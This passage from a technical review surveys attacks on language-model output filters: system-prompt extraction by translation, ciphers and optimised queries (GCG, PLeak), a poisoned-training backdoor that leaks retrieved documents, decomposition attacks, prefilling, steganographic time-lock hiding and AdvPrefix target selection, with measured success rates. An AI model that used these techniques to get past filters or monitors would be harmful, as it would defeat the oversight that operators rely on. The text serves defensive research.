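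An attacker can also ask for the text in another language. Microsoft's Bing Chat revealed what looked like its system prompt when asked in Japanese, but not when asked in English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a filter was blocking the English text. They had no official copy for comparison, so they could only check that versions obtained through different languages agreed. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they had a published copy. A version extracted in French and translated back was close to it, apart from three missing sentences and one extra. Extractions in other languages showed the same differences, so Anthropic may have edited the prompt in the meantime.

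### Are more capable models harder to filter?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their table that better models give attackers more ways around a filter, and that filtering is therefore unlikely to prevent prompt extraction as models improve. A plausible reason is that putting a symbol between several hundred words requires a model to follow an unusual instruction from start to finish, which Alpaca-7B apparently couldn't do. A model that can also apply ciphers gives the attacker more options.

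The table is weak evidence for a general trend, though. Its three models come from different families and differ in training data and chat training as well as size. A cleaner test would compare the small, medium and large versions of Llama-2-chat with the filter on. Zhang and colleagues compared these versions only without the filter, and recovery rose with size from 87.0% to 95.2%. Among three sizes of an earlier Vicuna version, recovery stayed flat at 93% to 95%.

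Their other evidence, also from the tests without a filter, is a correlation of 0.28 between a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and the share of prompts recovered from it. That accounts for about 8% of the variation between models, and with only eleven models the correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.6 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The tests recovered slightly fewer prompts from GPT-4, the strongest model in the group, than from GPT-3.5.

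A more capable model can do more kinds of rewriting, but its developer may also have trained it to decline requests for its system prompt in any form. The experiment shows that Alpaca-7B's inability to do the rewriting protected it. Models have become much more capable since 2023, so an operator shouldn't count on the same protection today. These results don't show how often a current model would agree to do the rewriting.

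### A backdoor that paraphrases

Training can also teach a small model to disguise its output. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the model's input. The attacker wants these documents, which for a medical chatbot might be private records.

Three known requests that directly ask a model to repeat its documents succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. On two larger models, the best of these requests succeeded in 73% and 89% of attempts. This fits the view that such requests fail on a weak model because it doesn't follow instructions well.

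Peng and colleagues then planted a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers with a code word. They replaced 5% of the examples in the model's final round of training with ones where the question ended with the code word and the answer repeated the documents from the input. The answers copied the documents exactly in one version of the attack and used paraphrases by GPT-4o in another.

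The researchers tested two defences on questions from a medical exam. They counted an attempt as successful if it extracted at least one of three retrieved documents. For paraphrases, a judge based on GPT-4 decided whether the essential information had survived.

| Defence | Success of exact copying | Success of paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| An instruction not to repeat the documents | 94.6% | 63.2% |
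| Output filter | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The filter in this test was less dependent on exact wording than a string filter. It compared the entities in the answer, such as names, places and dates, with those in the documents, and blocked the answer if the overlap exceeded 95%. It therefore caught about a third of the successful paraphrases, presumably those that kept nearly every entity. A lower threshold would catch more, but it could also block useful answers to medical questions, which are likely to share many entities with the documents they rely on.

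Even without a filter, the paraphrasing backdoor succeeded only about two thirds as often as the copying one. The figures don't show a single model switching to paraphrase when the filter blocked exact copies, since the attacker had to choose between copying and paraphrasing before training. This attacker can also tamper with training data, which is far more access than a user who types a request has.

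### Searching for a prompt that gets past the filter

A banned target string has an infinite loss, but the attacker chooses the target, and nothing in the search requires standard spelling. Let $p'$ be the model's probabilities after the ban, and let $U$ be a set of unlisted forms that the attacker could turn back into the secret. The attacker can search for the prompt $x$ with the lowest value of

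$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log\sum_{y\in U}p'(y\mid x)$$

This loss is finite as long as at least one form in $U$ has nonzero probability. GCG can then minimise it as before, provided the attacker knows or guesses what the list contains.

*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG, using 256 trigger tokens, made Llama-2-7b-chat print a fixed sequence of digits every time, although the digits had nothing to do with the conversation. This suggests that a search could also force a misspelt or broken-up word. However, longer targets were harder to force and needed longer triggers. "P-e-n-g-u-i-n" takes more tokens than "penguin", so a ban that blocks the usual spelling could at least make the attack harder, and the search may still fail to find a good prompt.

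A search by the same group shows how content can survive a penalty on its usual wording. The researchers used GCG to find prompts that made a list of refusal messages unlikely, hoping that the model would then comply with harmful requests. Llama-2 still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English, with one refusal beginning "Verily, I say unto thee". The search had met its objective, but the model refused in words that weren't on the list. A defender who penalises a list of harmful phrases faces the same problem as the attacker did here. The evidence is a few quoted answers from one model, with no success rate, and the list was used in the search objective, not to block the model's output.

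Geiping and colleagues also used GCG to extract system prompts from Llama-2-7b-chat, which had instructions to keep them secret. Triggers made only of non-alphabetic symbols recovered about 80% of the text on average, at least as much as triggers with ordinary letters. Only the attacker's prompt was restricted to these symbols; the model's output was unrestricted.

The closest test of an optimised prompt against an output filter is PLeak, an automated attack on system prompts. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, start with a set $D$ of stand-in system prompts and an open model. They look for a short query $x$ that makes the model repeat any of them, beginning with only the first $t$ tokens:

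$$\mathcal{L}(x,t)=-\sum_{s\in D}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(s_i\mid s,x,s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$th token of the stand-in prompt $s$. The model's input is all of $s$ followed by the query, and the loss is low if the model then starts to repeat $s$. The search uses gradients to propose token swaps, much as GCG does. When it can't improve the query further, it raises $t$ by 30 or 50 tokens and continues until $t$ covers the longest prompt. Starting with a small $t$ helps because a model that has correctly repeated the beginning of a text tends to carry on. Optimising a query of 8 to 16 tokens took about two hours on one high-end graphics card.

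To get past filters, Hui and colleagues add a request to change the answer in a reversible way, for example by putting a fixed prefix before each sentence or reversing the word order. They add this request after the optimisation, which runs without a filter.

Four optimised queries with the prefix request recovered the exact system prompts of 34 out of 50 applications (68%) on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots. The applications all had public system prompts, so the results could be checked. A filter that deleted any sentence identical to one in the system prompt reduced exact recovery to 15 applications (30%). For four other attacks, two with hand-written queries and two with optimised ones, the filter reduced exact recovery from between 2% and 20% to zero.

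The comparison may overstate the importance of PLeak's search. The other attacks asked for the prompt without any disguise, so a filter for identical sentences was bound to stop them. A fairer test would have added the same prefix request to all of them. The drop from 68% to 30% also suggests that the search often succeeded where the hand-written disguise failed, because many applications repeated the prompt but left out the prefix.

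The filter was also weak. A prefix leaves the words of a sentence in their original order, so the five-word filter of Zhang and colleagues would have caught any prefixed sentence of at least five words. Hui and colleagues considered filtering individual tokens but rejected this as too strict, because ordinary answers share many tokens with a system prompt.

Neither PLeak nor the work by Geiping and colleagues ran a search with a token ban on the model's output. The argument that a search could get around such a ban is based on the form of the loss and on these related results, and a direct measurement would be stronger evidence than either.

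### Normalising text before matching

An operator can counter many of these tricks with normalisation, which means converting both the text and the list to a standard form before comparing them. An alternative spelling fails to evade the filter if the conversion removes it.

| Change to the text | Conversion that undoes it |
|---|---|
| Different capitals | Convert everything to lower case |
| Extra spaces, tabs or line breaks | Delete all whitespace |
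| Symbols between words, comment marks | Delete everything except letters and digits |
| Digits or foreign letters that look like ordinary ones | Replace each with the letter it resembles |
| Caesar cipher | Try all 25 shifts |
| Renamed variables in code | Replace every name with the same placeholder |
| Translation | Translate the answer back |

Deleting symbols would have stopped the most successful request in the five-word test, and so would the measure that Zhang and colleagues used to judge success. This measure is the longest sequence of tokens that the guess and the secret share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Symbols between words only create gaps, so a filter that applied the measure to the words of the raw answer would have found the prompt. The filter would also have needed a limit on the size of the gaps, because a long answer may contain most words of a short prompt in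 the right order by accident.

Every conversion also makes some harmless texts look alike. With spaces deleted, "an open guinea pig cage" contains "penguin". Replacing all variable names with a placeholder makes many short, routine pieces of code identical, including loops that programmers legitimately write every day.

An operator also has to check that the conversion works as described. Copilot's filter supposedly ignored whitespace, yet Ippolito and colleagues got the Quake function past it by adding tabs at the start of each line. Ordinary suggestions also got through with altered spacing. They suspect the model had swapped tabs for spaces, but a filter that ignored whitespace should have ignored that too. GitHub had not published the filter's method, so nobody outside the company could find the cause.

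Misspellings take more resources to handle. A Bloom filter can only check for exact matches, because its hash functions send similar strings such as "Wildlife" and "Wildife" to unrelated positions. Recording every misspelling in advance would require far more storage. A run of ten tokens with 40 letters has 1,000 variants that differ in a single letter, so including these alone would increase MemFree's record from 1.6 gigabytes to about 1.6 terabytes. Missing letters, plurals and combinations of two errors would add more. Comparing each answer directly with a handful of secrets takes far fewer resources, so tolerating spelling errors is realistic for a short list but difficult for a whole training set.

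No conversion in the table handles synonyms or paraphrase, because a paraphrase has no single original form to restore. Ippolito and colleagues point to plagiarism detection tools, which already look for reworded text, but they expect that anticipating every style will become harder as models improve. The filter can also undo only the ciphers its operator thought of, so an attacker needs just one that the operator missed. Experiments with a few examples can't settle whether any filter could catch every reversible rewriting, because that is a mathematical question.

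An attacker can also spread a secret over many answers. Hui and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that each query could extract a piece too small to trigger a filter, and the attacker could then join the pieces. If a filter looks for runs of five words and no answer contains more than four consecutive words of the secret, the filter will miss it even if each answer is perfectly normalised. To catch it, the operator would have to compare the user's whole history with the list, but an attacker could evade this check by dividing the queries among several accounts.

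## Whether a filter could in principle catch every rewriting

Normalisation undoes only the rewritings an operator has thought of. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no output filter can catch every rewriting, however well it understands text.

They call a rule about tokens or strings syntactic censorship and a rule about meaning semantic censorship. An output classifier tries to enforce the second kind. Either kind of rule divides all the texts a model could write into a permitted set and a forbidden set.

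### The all-or-nothing theorem

A semantic rule against revealing the secret word "penguin" also forbids "crathva" if the reader knows that every letter has moved 13 places in the alphabet. Glukhov and colleagues therefore require a semantic filter to satisfy an invariance condition, under which any reversible transformation of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can undo it. A syntactic rule doesn't have to satisfy this condition, so a ban on the string "penguin" doesn't block "crathva".

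The proof also assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes. The filter receives only the finished answer, with no information about which transformations the reader can undo. Under these conditions, the filter must permit either every text or none.

Suppose a model can write only four texts, "penguin", "sparrow", "hello" and "goodbye", and the operator forbids only "penguin".

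1. A user tells the model to swap "penguin" and "sparrow" whenever it would write either, and to leave the other two texts alone. This is reversible, because a second swap restores the original.
2. The model is about to write "penguin", so it writes "sparrow". The user swaps back and reads "penguin".
3. By the invariance condition, the filter has to block "sparrow" for this user.
4. Another user may simply have asked about sparrows. The filter sees the same answer in both cases, so it has to block "sparrow" for everyone.
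5. Swapping "penguin" with "hello" and then with "goodbye" rules out those two texts in the same way, and nothing remains.

The argument starts from one forbidden text, so the operator can avoid this result only by forbidding nothing. The general proof has the same form. If at least one text is permitted and at least one is forbidden, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden one into the permitted one, which contradicts the invariance condition.

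The fourth step is the most questionable. "Sparrow" could be a disguised "penguin", and the proof treats it as one. An operator could instead block "sparrow" after a request to swap the words and allow it after a question about garden birds. That filter has to read the prompt as well as the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't cover such filters. The theorem also leaves out filters that examine the model's internal state.

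### What an attacker gains from a transformation

No real model can apply every reversible transformation, and most would need a description too long for any prompt. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, and writing down a typical one-to-one code that replaces each with another would take about 800 terabytes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models make mistakes even in arithmetic, but expect tools such as code interpreters to make up for this. Zhang and colleagues asked three models for a Caesar cipher and none could apply it properly, but a model that can run code needs only a few lines to do so.

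The proof still holds despite this objection because it requires only swaps, which take one sentence to describe. However, a swap may tell the user nothing. To ask the model to replace "penguin" with "sparrow", the user must already have "penguin" in mind. A user who doesn't know the secret could ask the model to replace "the secret word, whatever it is" with "sparrow", but the model would then write "sparrow" for any secret. The theorem shows that a permitted text can stand for a forbidden one, but not that an attacker can use this to obtain a text they don't have.

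Some codes give the attacker new information. If the attacker suspects that the secret is one of four birds, they can assign an innocent-looking greeting to each, and the model's choice of greeting reveals the right one. A cipher works on any secret, so the attacker doesn't need a list of candidates. Its output usually looks like gibberish, so a filter could block it, but the filter would also block harmless product codes and passwords.

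Glukhov and colleagues also describe how a user and a model could use Diffie–Hellman key exchange to agree on an encryption key while a filter reads every message. Suppose they openly agree on the prime 23 and the base 5. The user secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of $5^6$ after division by 23, which is 8. The model secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of $5^{15}$, which is 19. The user then computes $19^6$ and the model computes $8^{15}$, and both get the remainder 2, which is their key even though neither of them sent it. With a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the key from the messages. But the model has to keep its secret number somewhere while it calculates, so an operator who can read the model's working or its calls to a code interpreter can find the key.

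The theorem also requires a filter to make no mistakes, a standard that few operators need. If one "sparrow" in a million is a disguised "penguin", a filter that allows every "sparrow" makes one mistake in a million, but by this standard it fails, just as a filter that allows everything would. An operator would want to know how often a filter errs against real attackers, which has to be measured.

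### Answers that contain programs

Many models write computer code, and a filter may have to decide whether a program is malware. Glukhov and colleagues connect this task to Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

Given any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and deletes the user's files if Q ever finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when Q finishes. A perfect malware detector is impossible because it could be used to tell whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

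As Glukhov and colleagues note, the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't prove safe, although such a filter would block a lot of useful code. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a secret word, which does nothing when a computer reads it. The analogy fits prompts better, because a user can write instructions for decoding a request or encoding an answer, and an input filter may have to carry out those instructions to find out what they produce.

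### Lists of permitted answers

An operator can escape the all-or-nothing theorem by giving up semantic censorship and listing every permitted answer in advance. Glukhov and colleagues propose a version called Prompt Templates. The operator approves a small set of sentences with blanks, such as a meeting request with spaces for the sender, date and time, and a classifier picks the template that best fits the situation. A cipher is of little use against this filter because an encrypted secret has almost no chance of matching an approved sentence. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), presents syntactic censorship as an "initial attempt" at methods that can provide guarantees.

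The filter also blocks almost every harmless answer. That may be acceptable for an assistant that schedules meetings, but it would make a general chatbot useless. If the operator also restricts users to a list of approved requests, and the model always gives the same answer to the same request, a lookup table could replace the model.

Without such a restriction on requests, even a short list of permitted answers can leak a secret. Suppose the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no". Computers usually store each letter as eight bits, each 0 or 1, so "penguin" takes 56 bits. The user asks the model to answer "yes" if the first bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0, then asks about each remaining bit in a new conversation, and has the whole word after 56 questions. With $K$ permitted answers, each answer can carry up to $\log_2 K$ bits, so only a list with a single entry leaks nothing, and a list of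 1,024 templates could reveal the word in six answers.

Glukhov and colleagues present this as a worst case. The model has to find the right bit every time and answer without refusing, and they expected GPT-4 to struggle with the task. An input filter could also recognise the request. Longer secrets require more yes-or-no questions, and a document of 1,000 characters would need 8,000.

### Harmless answers that add up

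The attacker doesn't need a code if the forbidden content can be split into harmless parts and requested separately. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is a program that secretly records what someone types. The attacker asks for its components, each of which has legitimate uses, in separate conversations and then puts them together. A filter that checks one answer at a time never receives the finished program.

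The user has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues point out that although any text consists of letters, a model that prints the alphabet has not revealed every secret. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who understands the overall plan but lacks some of the details.

*LLM Censorship* made this argument with examples. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) turned it into an automated attack and measured how much an attacker learns. A small attacking model breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking subquestions, sends them to a larger model and combines the answers. The researchers took the forbidden questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons, and used only biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard also filtered the larger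 model's inputs and outputs.

They scored an attack by how far it raised the attacking model's confidence in the correct option, from $p_{\text{before}}$ to $p_{\text{after}}$:

$$\text{leakage}=p_{\text{after}}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 10% to 90% as for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final confidence separates them. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

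The researchers compared the subquestions with PAIR, an optimised attack that produces readable prompts. In PAIR, one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get another model to answer the forbidden question directly.

| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage from subquestions | Leakage from PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
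| Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Subquestions leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. They also set off the filters less often. With Mistral on chemistry, an attack, typically six exchanges long, triggered an average of 0.30 flags, compared with 2.07 for PAIR. The score may overstate what the larger model revealed, because it also counts anything the small model gained by working through the question in steps.

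Glukhov and colleagues also propose a defence that limits the expected leakage by giving the model's real answer with some probability and an empty answer otherwise. If the most revealing question would leak 1.0 and the operator's limit is 0.1, the defence gives real answers 10% of the time. Leakage can add up over several questions, so keeping the total for ten questions to 0.1 would mean giving real answers about 1% of the time, even if no answer makes another more revealing. Honest users lose the same share of answers wherever the defence applies. The operator would also have to know the greatest possible leakage over all questions and all the attackers it wants to guard against, which would be very hard to calculate for a real chatbot.

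### Filters with less computing power

More computing power wouldn't let a filter escape the all-or-nothing theorem, because an answer alone doesn't show how its reader will interpret it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of limit, which applies to filters without enough computing time to uncover hidden content.

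Their proofs use time-lock puzzles, calculations that take a long time to solve but that their creator can answer quickly. The creator multiplies two secret primes to get $n$ and picks a starting number $r$. The solution is the result of squaring $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

With the primes 7 and 11, $n$ is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The exponent $2^{10}=1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, and $2^4$ is 16. For very large primes, cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that anyone who doesn't know them has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help much.

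The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. The attacker then has a language model write an innocent prompt, but uses these bits in place of the random draws that normally pick the words. If two next words are equally likely, for instance, a 0 picks one and a 1 picks the other. The prompt reads normally, but anyone with the same language model can recover the bits from the choice of words. A target model built to look for such bits can solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it, but a filter that must run much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

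Ball and colleagues prove four results of this kind, three for filters on prompts and one for filters on answers:

| What the filter checks | Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Attacker and model share no secret | Those much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes |
| Prompts | Attacker and model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
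| Prompts | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
| Answers | The proof constructs both the model and the measure of harm | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes |

Theorists usually call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A filter "fails" here if it does hardly better than guessing at distinguishing harmful texts from innocent ones. The results also require the innocent texts to be varied enough to hide a message in.

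In the three results about prompts, the proof constructs a model that hides this behaviour and otherwise acts almost exactly like a given ordinary model. It doesn't show that any existing chatbot can be attacked this way. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, reply that an outside body may have to filter a model without seeing its internals, so its filter should work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to rule that out. This is a good objection to a universal guarantee, but we can infer little from it about how a filter would perform on a particular model. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is a stronger claim than the theorems support.

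The constructed model answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter might still catch the answer. The result about answers deals with this case by hiding the harmful content in the answer's choice of words. A filter that looks for gibberish also fails, because the answer reads like ordinary text. The measure of harm represents the outside world, which has time to solve the puzzle that hides the content.

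However, Ball and colleagues state that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer. The result therefore doesn't apply to a secret word in plain text. In the formal proof, the puzzle takes so long to solve that no practical reader could solve it either. A reader could solve a shorter puzzle, but it would only defeat filters with less computing time than the reader. The model also has to hide the content deliberately, and the result doesn't show that a user could get an ordinary model to do this.

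The 2026 paper includes small experiments with simple ciphers in place of time-lock puzzles. An older version of Llama Guard let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and 88% after the researchers encoded them with a Caesar cipher. The target model must decode the prompt before it can answer, and the researchers show two examples of Gemini 2.5 Flash doing this. They also cite a follow-up attack by Fairoze and colleagues that worked on several commercial chatbots. These attacks hide the request, and the model replies in ordinary language, so they don't test whether a model can hide harmful content in its answer.

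## Whether an attack needs the phrase that is blocked

If the filter blocks only words that an answer doesn't need, an attacker has no reason to disguise the answer. "Sure, here is", the opening that the GCG search tries to elicit, may be such a phrase.

### The attacker's goal and the search's goal

Suppose a user wants a chatbot's secret word, "penguin". Many different answers would do, including "The word is penguin" and "It's penguin, but don't tell anyone". Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of all of them. The best prompt $x$ is the one that gives this set the highest total probability, and Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write the goal as

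$$\min_{x}\;-\log\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}p(y\mid x)$$

They call this the oracle objective. Nobody can compute it for a realistic request because the set is too large. If an answer has 50 places where either of two words would do, that answer alone has about a quadrillion versions. A prefix-forcing objective replaces the whole set with one target string $x^{\star}$:

$$\min_{x}\;-\log p(x^{\star}\mid x)$$

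The probability of an opening is the total probability of every answer that starts with it. Some of those answers contain the secret and others don't, so a search can lower the loss on the opening by making useless answers more likely. This loss also doesn't count useful answers that start differently.

As a result, the two objectives can rank the same prompts in opposite orders. Suppose that a model reveals the secret in 10% of the answers that begin with "Sure", in 70% of those that begin with "Here", and in none of the others:

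| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sure" | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "Here" | 0 | 0.90 |
| Probability of any other opening | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Prefix-forcing loss for the target "Sure" | 0.05 | 3.91 |
| Chance that the answer contains the secret | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| The same chance after a ban on "Sure" | 0% | 64.3% |

A search for the prompt most likely to produce "Sure" would choose prompt A, although prompt B is more than six times as likely to work. Banning "Sure" makes prompt A useless but slightly improves prompt B, because the remaining tokens share the banned token's probability. The example is simplified, since a real prompt can also change what the model writes after each opening.

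### Why the opening has so much influence

An attack that targets the opening of an answer works well only if the rest of the answer depends on that opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that the way developers train models to refuse creates this dependence. They compared two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to refuse.

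The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers started each answer with "I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 16.4%. A longer refusal opening lowered it to 2.1%. In ordinary writing, a text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and the base model had already learned this pattern.

Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut and only make the model start with a refusal, because the rest of the answer follows from that start. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to the same instructions with one of two short refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position of a harmful answer, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. The difference was large for the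 first few tokens and much smaller after that.

They suggest two reasons why training mainly affects the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so the model never learns to do this. Later training rewards or penalises the model's own answers. A model that refuses from the first word almost never goes on to write harmful text, so it is rarely penalised for doing so.

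If this explanation is right, a model that has begun a harmful answer should often continue it. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the answer for the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer and in 57.0% when given 40, compared with close to zero when given none. GCG's target string exploits the same weakness, but the attack has to get the model to write the opening itself.

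### When the model writes the opening and the attack still fails

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with its usual kind of target on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all small open models from 2023 or 2024. They used 50 harmful requests and labelled the resulting 800 answers by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed to produce an answer that was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic, as the study required for a success.

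The researchers sorted the failures into three kinds. A direct refusal comes at the start of the response. An incomplete answer gives the opening and then stops or refuses. An unfaithful answer gives the opening and then continues with something else, such as a joke or a fictional version of the task. For a request for the secret word, an incomplete answer might end after "Sure, here is the secret word:", while an unfaithful one might continue with "abracadabra".

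The models differed greatly in how they failed. These are the rates for 20-token suffixes, according to an automatic judge that the researchers built:

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

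Gemma 2 hardly ever refused outright, yet attacks on it succeeded no more often than attacks on the others.

Among the 800 attacks, prompts with a lower loss did not succeed more often, which suggests that the opening is not enough. Direct refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced them, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

The search might still have been at fault if it found prompts that produced the opening but confused the model. To check this, Zhu and colleagues prefilled the target string, which reduces the loss to zero without a search. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG because many answers were still incomplete or unfaithful.

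*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar case from Gemma 1.1, an earlier model. A GCG suffix gave the target opening a probability of more than 60%, but the model completed the answer harmlessly.

These failures do not necessarily contradict the prefilling results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because the two experiments prefilled different text. Qi and colleagues used the first tokens of real harmful answers, which can already contain some of the harmful content. Zhu and colleagues used "Sure, here is" followed by a restated request, which contains none of it. They also set a stricter standard for success and mostly tested newer models.

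A filter that blocks "Sure, here is" will stop some answers that would have ended harmlessly, in a joke or a disclaimer. Those attacks would have failed anyway, so an operator who counts each blocked answer as a prevented attack will overestimate the filter's effect.

### Judges that mistake an opening for a success

Automatic judges made a similar mistake. Zhu and colleagues compared their hand labels with the verdicts of three widely used language-model judges, from the test collections HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongReject. On Gemma 2, the true success rate was 10%, but the judges' verdicts gave rates of up to nearly 40%.

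None of the three judges counted direct refusals as successes. Their errors came from incomplete and unfaithful answers. Two of them labelled an answer unsafe when it contained only the opening sentence. All three did the same with an answer that responded to a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice about seeds and watering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers worked with answers from older models, which mostly either refused or complied in full.

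The researchers built their own judge by giving Llama-3.1-70B instructions that emphasise completeness and faithfulness and asking it to explain its reasoning before deciding. It agreed with the hand labels more often than the others did:

| Judge | Agreement with people, four models | Agreement with people, Gemma 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.6% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 77.0% |
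| StrongReject | 89.3% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' own | 91.8% | 86.0% |

When few attacks succeed, a poor judge can still agree with people most of the time. With a true success rate of 10%, a judge that labelled every attack on Gemma 2 a failure would have agreed with people about 90% of the time, more often than any judge in the table. StrongReject also had an advantage, because it gives a score between 0 and 1 and the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same answers.

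### Other openings

The usual target, "Sure, here is", is also harder to reach than it needs to be on Llama 3, which tends to begin its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". The attack didn't need the word "Sure" on this model. When Zhu and colleagues shortened the target to "Here is" and ran GCG again, the search reached lower losses, and the success rate stayed the same or rose slightly.

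They then automated the choice of target opening. Uncensored models, typically chat models altered to stop them refusing, drafted answers to each request, while the attacked model's own probabilities steered the wording towards its usual style. The researchers cut openings of various lengths from these drafts. For each opening, they measured how often the model went on to give a complete and faithful answer when the opening was prefilled, and calculated how likely the model was to produce the opening before any optimisation. A good target does well on both measures, but they often conflict because a longer opening commits the model more firmly to answering and is also less likely to be produced.

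The final choice depended mainly on the completion rate, because Zhu and colleagues multiplied its logarithm by 20 before adding the logarithm of the probability. An opening with twice the completion rate of another therefore scores higher even if it is up to $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less likely before the search. They relied on the search to make the chosen opening more likely.

GCG itself stayed the same, with only the target replaced. The researchers tried it both with a 20-token suffix after the request and with a prompt of 40 tokens written entirely by the search:

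| Model | Suffix, usual target | Suffix, selected target | Whole prompt, usual target | Whole prompt, selected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.0% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3 | 12.8% | 54.6% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 16.8% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 11.2% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

Success rose most on Llama 3, from 14% to 80% for whole prompts. With a 40-token suffix and four alternative targets at once, it rose from 16% to 70%. Most of the gain for whole prompts came from answers that had previously stopped short. Incomplete answers fell from 35.5% to 2.3%, and unfaithful ones from 34.2% to 17.8%. The same change of target raised the success rate of a second search method, AutoDAN, from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama 3.

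The same judge chose the openings and scored the final answers, so its particular mistakes could have inflated the gains. The gains were also large when other judges scored the answers. On Llama 3, the success rate rose from 27.8% to 82.2% with HarmBench's judge and from 14.5% to 84.2% with StrongReject's. Zhu and colleagues say that none of the answers contained materially harmful information that isn't already on the internet, so "success" here means that the model complied and is a poor measure of how much damage the answer could do.

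### Rewarding the harmful answer itself

A selected opening is still a single phrase standing in for a large set of answers. Geisler and colleagues removed the fixed target and searched for prompts whose answers score well with a judge:

$$\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

Here $R(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$, between 0 and 1, and the formula gives the average score over the answers the model might write. If the judge gave 1 to every answer in $\mathcal{Y}$ and 0 to all others, this average would equal the sum in the oracle objective, so the search would optimise for the attacker's true goal.

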